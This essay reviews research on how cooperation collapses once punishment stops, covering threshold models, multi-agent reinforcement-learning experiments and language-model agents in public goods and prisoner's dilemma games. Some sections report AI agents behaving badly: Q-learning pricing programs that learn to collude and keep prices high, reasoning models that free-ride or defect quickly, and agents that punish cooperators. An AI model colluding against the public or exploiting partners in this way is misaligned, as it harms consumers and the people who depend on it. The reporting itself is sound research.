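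Granovetter imagines 100 people who each join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter and the riot ends there. The two crowds are almost identical, which nobody could have guessed from the outcomes.

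If $r(t)$ is the share of people rioting at step $t$ and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or less, then

$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)].$$

Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation of the thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2. Applying the rule step by step shows how long the cascades take.

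| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final number of rioters | Steps to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | About 4 | – |
| 12.5 | Nearly 100 | 19 |
| 15 | Nearly 100 | 7 |

When the thresholds have a standard deviation of 12.5, only 11 people have joined after 14 steps. Two steps later there are 19, and three steps after that nearly everyone has joined. Someone watching the early steps could easily conclude that the cascade would not spread much further. In the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, one person joins at each step and the cascade takes 100 steps. The speed of a complete collapse therefore depends on how the thresholds are distributed.

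Identical people are an extreme case of bunching. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which everyone would join as soon as one other person did. Nobody starts, even though every member is keen to take part. If an outsider broke a window in front of them, they would all join at the next step.

The same applies to beliefs about punishment. Suppose 100 identical agents all hold the Beta(9, 1) belief and see the same violations. They all keep cooperating through eight unpunished violations, then all defect after the ninth. They switch together because they draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, not because they react to one another as they would in a cascade. In a mixed population, the agents with weaker beliefs would defect first, which would give others some warning and perhaps time to punish them. Copies of a single AI model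 are closer to the identical case than people are, although copies that choose partly at random can still act differently.

A little randomness can greatly change the outcome. Macy and Evtushenko repeated Granovetter's bell-curve example at the critical spread of 12.2, but let agents act against their thresholds by mistake an average of 3 per cent of the time. Without errors, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With errors, cascades reached everyone within about 25 steps in groups of 100 and within about 10 steps in groups of 1,000. Larger groups are more likely to include enough agents who act early by mistake. Outcomes in groups of ten remained hard to predict.

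The speed also depends on who sees the violation. Suppose 100 players are reshuffled into groups of four every round, and anyone who has seen an unpunished free-rider stops contributing for good. If everyone sees the first free-rider, they all stop in the next round. If only groupmates see it, the number of free-riders goes from 1 to 4 and then to about 15, 47 and 92, so the collapse takes about five rounds. If the groups were fixed, free-riding would never spread beyond the first group. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found a similar effect in simulations where a committed minority spreads a new convention to its neighbours. Movement among the minority sped up the change more than anything else.

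The best-known experimental figure for a tipping point also comes from conventions. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members each proposed a name for a face in a photograph, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they did not. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always proposed a different one.

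When the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up 25 to 27 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the confederates failed in one and succeeded in the other, where they had a single extra member. The results fitted a model in which people choose the name that would have paid best over their last dozen or so interactions. In that model, a smaller minority can change the group's choice if people have shorter memories.

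The 25 per cent figure does not apply to costly cooperation. A new name is worth using only if enough other people use it, so the confederates had to become common before others gained by switching. In a public goods game, players gain from the start by keeping their tokens unless somebody punishes them, so a lone free-rider may be enough to start a collapse. With strong punishment, a group might withstand a share of free-riders far above 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that the figure isn't universal, even for conventions.

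### Testing enforcement with rules that hardly matter

If weak evidence makes beliefs fragile, a group could protect itself by giving its members more chances to see whether others enforce the rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) simulates this idea using "silly rules", such as dress codes, which harm no one directly when broken. It gives the example of the Awá people of Brazil, whose men use only dark feathers on their arrows and mock the one man who uses bright ones.

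Each simulated group has 100 agents, and each agent either always punishes violations or never does. Agents don't know how many of the others are punishers. In every interaction two agents meet, and the computer makes one the potential victim and the other a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff each time to show what they are, so everyone can tell how the bystander would react.

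When the rule is important, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. When the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses but still learns about the bystander. Ignoring the small signalling cost, belonging to the group is worthwhile if more than half of its members are punishers. Agents can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. Those who leave learn nothing more, so they never have a reason to return.

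Interactions involving silly rules are added to the important ones. If 90 per cent of interactions involve silly rules, an agent has nine of these for every important one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings.

The groups were stable at the start, with 60 per cent of agents punishers and every agent holding a correct, well-supported belief about that share, Beta(30, 20). Silly rules only harmed these groups, because agents had little left to learn. When signalling lowered payoffs by a relatively large amount, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed.

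The researchers then made agents less certain about the share of punishers by changing their belief to Beta(1.2, 0.8), but left the true share at 60 per cent. The expected share was still 0.6, but it now rested on the equivalent of 2 observations instead of 50. An agent with the original belief would have to meet ten non-punishers in a row before its estimate fell to 0.5, whereas an agent with the new belief would drop to 0.4 after meeting one. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine in ten rules were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before they stabilised.

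In the last set of simulations, agents again held the Beta(1.2, 0.8) belief, but only 40 per cent were punishers, so they were better off leaving. Most groups with many silly rules collapsed within a few time steps, while groups with few silly rules took much longer.

Both results follow from how quickly agents learn. In five time steps, an agent makes five observations if there are no silly rules and 50 if nine rules in ten are silly. The table shows how many agents would by then estimate the share of punishers at less than half, if nobody had left.

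| True share of punishers | No silly rules | Nine in ten rules are silly |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (members should stay) | 32% wrongly pessimistic | 6% wrongly pessimistic |
| 40% (members should leave) | 68% rightly pessimistic | 90% rightly pessimistic |

Wrongly leaving a group early on matters more than wrongly staying, because an agent that leaves cannot return, while one that stays keeps learning and can leave later. A run of bad luck can therefore empty a group even though it still has all its punishers. Silly rules make such runs less harmful, because most of the bad luck then occurs when nothing is at stake.

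In these simulations, a group collapses because members leave, not because they switch from contributing to free-riding. The agents also assume that the share of punishers is fixed, although departures can change it. Researchers have since trained reinforcement-learning agents in a world with a silly rule, where they have to learn both to follow the rule and to punish violations.

The comparison of speeds also depends on how one counts time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure it in important interactions, so a time step includes ten interactions in a group with many silly rules but only one in a group without them. If each interaction took equally long, five time steps in the first group would last as long as 50 in the second, and much of the difference in speed could disappear. Silly rules would still let members discover that enforcement had failed before many of them had been hurt.

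## Reinforcement-learning populations with and without punishment

A reinforcement-learning agent starts by acting almost at random and learns to repeat actions that earned reward. It learns to contribute only if contributing has earned more reward than free-riding, and to punish only if punishing has been rewarded. Nobody explains the game to it, so it learns about punishment only from the rewards it has received. If free-riders become rare, agents also get little practice at punishing them.

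In most of the experiments below, cooperation depends on someone continuing to have a reason to punish. Researchers know less about how fast cooperation collapses when punishment stops, because they have mostly compared populations trained with and without punishment. Few have removed punishment from a population that had already learned to cooperate.

### How a learner finds out that punishment has stopped

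Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a score for each action in each situation. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, write the rule for updating the score as

$$Q_{s,a} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_{s,a} + \alpha\left(\pi + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{s',a'}\right),$$

where the agent took action $a$ in situation $s$, earned $\pi$ and ended up in situation $s'$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 in their simulations, so each experience moves the score a tenth of the way towards its new value. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The agent normally takes the action with the highest score, but 1 per cent of the time it picks an action at random. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table of scores.

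The four-player game shows what this implies for a threat that has become empty. Suppose agents ignore future rewards and have trained with three punishers who each assign two points. They score contributing at 32 and free-riding at 26. Then all punishment stops. Free-riding now earns 44, but an agent discovers this only when it happens to free-ride. After $k$ unpunished attempts, its score for free-riding is

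$$44 - 18 \times 0.9^k,$$

which passes 32 on the fourth attempt. An agent that picks one of two actions at random 1 per cent of the time free-rides by chance about once in 200 rounds, so four attempts take about 800 rounds. One of the four agents will usually get there sooner.

The others react much faster. Once one agent free-rides in every round, the other three each earn only 24 tokens by contributing. Because they contribute in nearly every round, their score for contributing falls below 26 within 14 rounds, and they begin to try free-riding too. Cooperation in such a group could last for hundreds of rounds after punishment had stopped, then start to break down within about 14 rounds of the first lasting defection.

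A basic Q-learner also learns nothing from watching others escape punishment, because it updates its scores only for actions it has taken itself. A person who sees a groupmate free-ride unpunished may conclude that the threat is empty, but the Q-learner responds to the lack of punishment only through the fall in its own earnings.

### Harvesting a shared resource

Early experiments with deep reinforcement learning gave agents a way to disable one another and let them learn when to use it. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) put two agents in a game called Gathering, where each apple earned one point. An agent could fire a beam at its rival, and two hits temporarily removed the rival from the game. Neither agent gained or lost points from a hit. After 40 million steps of training, agents used the beam more often when apples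 were scarce than when they were plentiful. They used it to compete for apples, so the ability to hurt others did not by itself produce punishment of free-riders.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) added a resource, apples, that agents could destroy. Apples grew back faster where other apples remained nearby. If agents took every apple in an area, nothing grew there until the next 1,000-step episode began. A single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. In groups, when one agent held back, it mostly left more apples for the others.

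For about 900 episodes the agents were too unskilled to do much harm. They then became good enough at harvesting to exhaust the apples about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, around episode 1,500, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random. All the agents had been learning to harvest faster, and sustainability had been declining steadily before it dropped sharply, so no single defection set off the collapse.

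The groups recovered as agents learned to "tag" one another with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps, and they eventually collected slightly more than at the start. Agents in a comparison without tagging learned much less sustainable behaviour. However, tagging seems to have worked mainly by reducing the number of agents harvesting at any moment, which is how Perolat and colleagues explain the recovery. This explanation does not require agents to have held back for fear of being tagged.

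Their experiment also shows that a population can stop using a sanction before it needs one. Early in training, when apples were plentiful, agents found no benefit in tagging and soon stopped doing it. They resumed tagging only after the apples had become scarce. During the roughly 600 episodes between the start of the collapse and the start of the recovery, the agents had the beam but had not learned to use it in a way that protected the apples.

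### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Three years later, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied punishment tied to a rule. They trained populations of 12 learners, with eight playing in each episode of 1,000 steps. Agents earned four points for each berry they ate. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous, and an agent that ate it earned only one point per berry, starting 100 steps later. The delay made it hard for agents to learn which kind had harmed them.

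Every agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. In one set of populations, eating the poisonous berry broke a rule, and the other agents saw the offender change colour. An agent that hit a marked offender received 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappeared. In a second set, another, harmless berry was also forbidden, a "silly rule" like those in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation. A third set had no rules.

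With these payoffs, firing at other agents gains points on average only if more than 57 per cent of the hits land on marked offenders, since each correct hit earns 15 points and each mistaken one loses 20. Eating the harmless forbidden berry gains points on average only if the chance of a hit is below about 11 per cent, since the berry is worth four points and a hit takes away 35. Agents therefore have no reason to obey until others punish fairly accurately.

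The populations learned in three stages. First, agents stopped hitting unmarked agents, since those hits cost both sides points. Next, punishment of marked agents rose steeply as agents got better at finding and hitting offenders. Then agents began to avoid forbidden berries, and punishment fell because there were fewer offenders. Without any rule, populations never learned to avoid the poisonous berries.

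Populations with the extra rule at first ate more forbidden berries and punished more than populations with only the poison rule. Later they ate fewer, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. They also earned significantly more in the third and fourth tenths of training. This advantage did not last until the end, perhaps because enforcing a useless rule lowers the group's earnings. Even a correct punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points, and a mistaken one lowers it by 55.

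Some populations with only the poison rule later relapsed into hitting unmarked agents often, but no population with both rules did. Köster and colleagues do not settle on a cause and note that such instability is common in deep reinforcement learning. A lack of recent practice doesn't seem enough to explain the relapses. Compliance had left the agents with few offenders to punish, but the populations with both rules ended up punishing even less, and their aim stayed accurate. The amount of practice they had early on may have mattered more.

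*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, the 2022 journal version, supports this emphasis on early practice. It argues that the skill of punishing carries over from one rule to another, whereas agents must learn to comply with each rule separately. An extra rule therefore gives agents more practice at punishing, and better enforcement makes every rule easier to learn.

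The experiment is a better model of enforcement than of cooperation. Berries were abundant, and the poison reduced only the eater's own rewards, so no agent was free-riding on a shared good. The environment also marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, which removed the second-order free-rider problem.

### Forgetting what to punish

Clean Up, a game that Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2018, comes closer to a public goods game. Agents eat apples, but the apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning up pollution. Everyone can eat the apples, so each agent does best if others do the cleaning. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) used a harder version with two kinds of pollution. Apples grew well only if the agents concentrated on cleaning one kind, and not at all if they cleaned both equally.

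Agents could "zap" each other with a beam. The first hit froze the target for 25 steps and marked it. A second hit while the mark lasted removed the target for 25 steps and deducted ten points from its score. Ordinary learners had the beam too, but nothing encouraged them to use it against free-riders, and they could also use it to compete for apples.

Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents an additional neural network that predicted whether the group would punish a given behaviour. It learned from every punishment in the population, including ones the agent had not witnessed. An agent received a bonus for zapping when the network predicted punishment and a penalty twice as large for zapping when it did not. Groups of these agents concentrated on one kind of pollution more successfully than ordinary learners and earned significantly more. They did not zap less, so the improvement must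 have come from how they used zapping.

This worked only if the researchers stopped the network from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it continue, the group's earnings rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but suggest two possibilities. As free-riding became rare, agents may still have hit cooperators by accident, and the network may then have learned to recommend punishing cooperators. Or the network may have forgotten how to treat free-riders because it no longer saw any, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting.

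In either case, successful punishment would remove the examples of violations that agents need to keep punishing correctly. If forgetting is the cause, agents would continue to comply because of past punishment, even though those who used to punish them would no longer recognise a violation. Stopping the network from learning avoids this problem but also prevents it from learning about new kinds of violation.

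Agents can also learn the wrong norm from their group. In another game, agents did best if they all planted berries of one colour, and each preferred either red or green. Some groups nevertheless settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because chance patterns in early planting and punishing had reinforced it.

### Giving agents a reason to punish

In Köster and colleagues' game, the environment rewarded agents for punishing offenders. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) show in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* that the size of such a reward matters a great deal. Populations of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each. When one agent punished another, the punisher lost ten points and the target lost three. Agents that punished a defector also received a bonus of seven points in one version and twelve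 in the other.

With the smaller bonus, punishing a defector left the punisher three points worse off. Agents did not learn to punish, and every population failed to cooperate, including those whose agents had public reputations and could choose their partners, which in theory might have rewarded punishers indirectly. With the larger bonus, punishers came out two points ahead, and every population learned to cooperate.

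When agents could punish only their own partners, they punished cooperators as well as defectors for about the first 140 episodes. They then learned that punishing defectors was profitable, and cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. By episode 475, punishment had fallen to its lowest level in any version of the experiment, because few defectors remained. Cooperation then stabilised somewhat below the level in populations where outsiders could also punish. Dasgupta and Musolesi attribute the gap to the lack of continuing pressure on the remaining defectors.

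In populations without partner choice, small increases in cooperation after episode 750 led to more free-riding and then to more punishment. These cycles stayed small. Each outbreak of free-riding made punishment profitable again, whereas in Sasaki and Uchida's model each outbreak makes punishers scarcer. The agents also made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random, so they kept trying punishment.

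*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding agents for punishing is unrealistic. But in its tests on four grid games, most agents that were simply given the option to punish did not learn to use it effectively. Tang and colleagues instead made agents punish by a fixed rule. A separate network learns which actions by others reduce the agent's reward. The agent punishes those actions, more severely when they do more harm, and gives up some of its own reward to do so.

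The public goods game has five players and a marginal per-capita return (MPCR) of 0.6, meaning that each token contributed returns 0.6 to every player. A player who keeps a token therefore gains 0.4, so in theory four punishers deter free-riding if each takes more than 0.1. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.2 from each punisher produced full cooperation only if punishing cost no more than 0.4, while a penalty of 0.3 did so at every cost up to 1.4. Agents that trained together seldom had to punish each other once they had learned to avoid being punished.

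Accuracy mattered more than frequency. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, total rewards fell from about 120 to 32 in a snow-clearing game and from 439 to 61 in a foraging game.

The agents punish less if punishment has not reduced defection. Tang and colleagues divide the game into windows of time and set the probability of punishment to one minus the share of past windows in which it failed. This keeps agents from wasting rewards on an opponent who won't change, but it also lets a stubborn free-rider reduce the punishment by ignoring it. In the five-player game, with their penalty of 0.7, four punishers take 2.8 from a free-rider who gains 0.4. Free-riding therefore yields a net gain once the probability of punishment falls below one in seven. By their formula, that happens in the tenth window if a player free-rides from the start and never responds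 to punishment.

The threat lasts longer after a long period of cooperation. The formula counts a window with almost no defection as a success, so after 90 such windows a free-rider would have to endure about 540 failed ones to bring the probability down to one in seven.

### Sharp transitions and gradual erosion

Agents can also punish by withdrawing their own cooperation. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated two Q-learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no separate punishment. Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator received $1+b$, and the cooperator lost $b$.

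In one version, both players based their next move on what the first player had just done. With $b$ at 0.2, they learned to cooperate, but the second player sometimes began to exploit the first. The first player kept cooperating for a while, then defected every other round. The second player's earnings fell, and it went back to cooperating.

Each of these repairs made the first player less willing to cooperate again, because it still cooperated in alternate rounds while punishing, and the second player exploited it each time. Its score for returning to cooperation after a defection fell a little further with every dispute, until it stopped returning and both players defected. Average cooperation had stayed above 80 per cent until then, so the average showed little sign of this decline.

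The pair did rebuild cooperation, but recovery began only when both players happened to cooperate at random in the same round. Each player moved at random 1 per cent of the time, and about half of those moves were cooperative, so this happens about once in 40,000 rounds.

In another version, each player looked only at its own last move. Mutual cooperation was stable when $b$ was below about 0.22, and only mutual defection was stable above about 0.32. In between, either could last, depending on where the players started. This suggests hysteresis. If $b$ rose above 0.32 for long enough to make a cooperating pair defect, lowering it to 0.3 would probably not restore cooperation.

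Public goods games without punishment have thresholds too. Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing with four neighbours. Cooperation survived only if the multiplier was above about 3.29 (an MPCR of 0.66). When players instead copied successful neighbours, the threshold was about 4.59 (an MPCR of 0.92). *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, by Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), describes a related model in which cooperation rises abruptly twice, first from zero to a moderate level and then to a high one.

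These transitions are sudden in that a small change in payoffs can greatly change a population's final level of cooperation. This differs from a sudden collapse during play, because the population may still take a long time to reach that level. Just above the threshold in the grid simulations, about half the players cooperated at first, and the share then declined gradually.

### Forcing a defection and removing the punisher

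A direct test would be to train a population with punishment, make one agent free-ride, prevent the others from punishing it, and count the rounds until cooperation halves. Two experiments each cover only part of this test, so we mostly have to infer how trained agents respond when they see free-riding go unpunished.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning programs to set prices for competing firms, and the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. The researchers then made one program defect by cutting its price for a single period. Its rival punished the defection by cutting its own price, and over the next several periods both gradually returned to the high price.

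The programs could respond this quickly because they had already learned what to do after a price cut. An agent can use a response already stored in its scores in the next round, but learning a new one may take hundreds or thousands of rounds. Cooperation in a population could therefore collapse within a few rounds if the agents had learned in training to defect after an unpunished violation. If they had never encountered such a violation, their first reaction would depend on how their training happened to carry over.

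Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, removed the punisher from populations that had learned to cooperate. Two agents played one of three simple games while a third, the planner, learned to reward and punish them to raise their total earnings. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the agents learn for another 4,000.

| Game | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Mutual cooperation with the planner | 4,000 episodes after the planner was switched off |
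|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | −1 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later relied on punishing defection, which required less intervention once defection was rare. Its payments and penalties shrank towards zero, but cooperation still broke down when the threat of punishment was removed. In the stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating if the other agent cooperates, so the planner was needed only to get cooperation started.

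Baumann and colleagues report where cooperation ended up rather than how quickly it fell, but their learning rule implies a slow start. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. If both agents cooperate with probability $p$ and have a learning rate of $\eta$, then without the planner

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When the planner was switched off, $p$ was about 0.993, where the right-hand side is about 1,500 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. Cooperation should therefore have barely changed for a long time and then fallen steeply. The delay comes from the way these agents learn, since they adjusted to their exact expected rewards and did not have to discover by chance that the punishment had gone.

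The same reasoning suggests that cooperation was still declining in Chicken, where the outcome varied widely between runs. Mutual cooperation is not stable in that game without the planner. But the gain from defecting against a cooperator is only half that in the prisoner's dilemma, so agents that start from almost full cooperation learn to defect about half as fast.

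## Language-model agents in public goods and commons games

A language model can work out from the rules, before the first round, that free-riding earns more when nobody punishes it, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn this from its own rewards. The language model's training text also probably includes accounts of how people have played such games. Its contributions therefore need not depend on punishment the way people's do. In experiments so far, some LLM agents act as people do, contributing less when punishment is impossible and keeping their contributions up when it is possible. Others contribute about the same either way, and some stop cooperating even when sanctions are available.

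### Contributions with and without punishment

*Bias Cascade* (2026) examines whether language models reproduce known effects in social science. It reports a five-round run that closely follows the human pattern. The table shows average contributions as a share of the maximum.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment | 46% | 29% | 19% | 9% | 0% |
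| With punishment | 49% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Without punishment, contributions fell below half their starting level within two rounds, whereas among people this usually takes six to ten. When agents could punish, they did so at the start and never again, yet contributions held steady. In every repetition, these agents used punishment and ended with higher contributions than agents who could not punish. The game was short, so if the agents knew when it would end, part of the steep fall may have come from agents contributing less as the end approached.

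Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found almost the opposite with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Groups of four agents played Herrmann and colleagues' ten-round game under 360 combinations of model size, randomness, wording and other settings. Contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round in Teo's human comparison data, but the agents' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Only a few combinations produced a decline, the steepest being 0.63 tokens a round.

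The agents responded to one another's contributions. Teo asked them how much they would contribute if the others gave various amounts, much as Fischbacher and Gächter did with people. In the largest model, each extra token from the others raised the agent's own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, about the same as for human conditional cooperators. Smaller models responded less. Teo concludes that the largest model has a human-like rule for responding to others but does not revise its expectations during the game.

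Whether contributions decline depends on how much agents give when others give nothing, as well as on how strongly they respond to what others give. Agents that each give 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average will settle at 10 tokens, even if they update their expectations perfectly. The average contribution table from Zurich, by contrast, leads to less than 2 tokens.

The Qwen agents also showed no reliable end effect. When told in the prompt that it was the final round, the largest model contributed its usual amount at all but one level of randomness. Andreoni's partners had cut their contributions by more than half by the final round. Teo cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which models did defect in the last round, and suggests that more capable models may be able to reason backwards from the end.

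In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open models through several games, including a ten-round public goods game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. Eight of the eleven models compared contributed close to the human level in the first round, but no model matched human contributions at the end.

Agents' instructions can affect cooperation more than the option to punish does. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) adapted Fehr and Gächter's game, including the punishment stage, and found that agents told to maximise their final earnings contributed almost nothing. One of Teo's prompts also told agents to maximise their own earnings. It had no clear effect on average, though it led larger models to contribute less. Results from one model and one set of instructions are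 therefore a poor guide to results from others.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted for language models an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between groups with and without sanctions. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and contributed up to 20 tokens, and the program multiplied each group's pot by 1.6. Agents in the group with sanctions then had 20 more tokens to spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent could either take three tokens from another agent or give that agent one.

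Agents saw their own choices, stated reasons and earnings from the last five rounds, along with anonymous records of what everyone else did. They could not talk to one another or track anyone from round to round, and the prompts did not include a goal.

The agents could have deterred a free-rider at little cost. If all seven are in the group with sanctions, one that keeps its 20 tokens gains 15.4 tokens, but the other six can take 18 from it by spending one each.

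| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or less | Punishments per 100 rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 22 |
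| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 8 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 60 |

The first four models are conventional. The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each row averages five runs, except the rows for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, which show one run each.

The conventional models raised their contributions to a high level and kept them there. The o1-mini agents' contributions fell to zero within the 15 rounds, and these agents abandoned the group with sanctions. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini agents gave about 10 tokens throughout, whatever happened in the game. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high reasoning effort fluctuated.

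In the human experiment, people punished 166 times for every 100 times they rewarded, whereas all the models rewarded more than they punished. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so the agents' average earnings roughly indicate how much they punished. By that calculation, each GPT-4o agent spent about 0.04 tokens a round on punishment, each DeepSeek-V3 agent about 0.7 and each Llama agent about 1.1.

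The experiment provides no evidence of whether the cooperative models would punish a free-rider, because their agents never contributed 5 tokens or less. Punishment may have been rare because the agents were unwilling to punish or because they had little reason to. Placing an outside free-rider in the group would have helped to settle this.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini with different payoffs and a more story-like prompt, and the contrast between the two models largely remained. But they ran their experiments from January to March 2025, and most of the models they tested date from 2024. The more recent studies in this section use different games or mostly small open models, so they do not show whether today's strongest models would make the same choices.

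### Cooperation that does not rest on a threat

When Teo added a punishment stage to the Qwen game, final-round contributions fell at all six model sizes, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments that Teo cites, punishment raised them from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

Misdirected punishment may be part of the reason. Three of the six models tended to punish high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Retaliation doesn't explain this antisocial punishment, because agents that had just lost tokens were hardly more likely to punish in the next round. Two of the three models already punished high contributors more in round 1, before anyone could have had a grievance.

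The design may also have weakened the threat of punishment. When the program could not read an agent's reply, it recorded no punishment. More seriously, the contribution prompts that Teo reprints do not mention punishment. If agents received no other information, they could learn about punishment only from unexplained drops in their earnings. The experiment would then show how agents react to losing tokens, but not whether a threat known in advance can deter them.

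The results without punishment don't have this problem, and they matter more for hollow deterrents. In the final round, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agents still gave 15.6 of their 20 tokens although nobody could punish them. If agents contribute that much without any threat, their cooperation doesn't depend on one, so it need not fall when they discover that a threat is empty. In the *Bias Cascade* run, by contrast, contributions ended at 56 per cent with punishment and zero without it, so cooperation could fall much further if agents discovered that the threat was empty.

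Running a population without punishment for many rounds would therefore be a useful first check, but not a conclusive one. An ignored violation can also suggest that free-riding is acceptable, as the fine in Haifa may have done, and a game that never had punishment would not capture that effect.

Researchers can also tell agents how to respond to punishment. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) had eight agents eat out in groups and split the bill, so that anyone who ordered the expensive meal passed on part of its cost. The prompts assigned strategies, one of which was to defect until punished and cooperate from then on. Agents could later copy others who had done better. Punishment strengthened cooperation, but some agents had been instructed to respond that way. The result shows that language models can follow a strategy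 based on deterrence, but it is weaker evidence that punishment deters them when nobody tells them how to react.

### Reasoning and the first defection

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, measured how five small open models react to defection in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In 30-round games against programmed opponents, Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, cooperated 93 percentage points less often after the opponent had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model, cooperated 28 points more often after being exploited. In a group of agents that react like Qwen3-8B, one defection could spread almost at once, while agents that react like Llama-3.1-8B might keep cooperating with a free-rider indefinitely.

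Jung and colleagues also had five agents play ten rounds in every possible pairing and recorded when each agent first defected. People in such games often cooperate for several rounds and then switch to defection near the end. The agents' behavior was less regular. Some defected early by chance or switched back and forth, so a first defection did not always mean that cooperation was about to collapse.

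Having two persistent cooperators in the group changed when the other three agents first defected. Compared with agents in a society without persistent cooperators, reasoning models first defected about 0.6 rounds later, and conventional models about 1.4 rounds earlier.

Qwen3-8B's written reasoning suggests that it defected because it considered only the payoff from a single round. If $p$ is the chance that the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns $3p$ points on average and defecting always earns more, at $4p+1$. The calculation is correct for one round but leaves out how defecting affects later rounds. When Jung and colleagues reminded the model that maximising each round's payoff might not produce the highest total, it cooperated more steadily with generous opponents and defected later in the small society. It still quickly stopped cooperating with exploitative opponents. The reminder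 had little effect on Llama.

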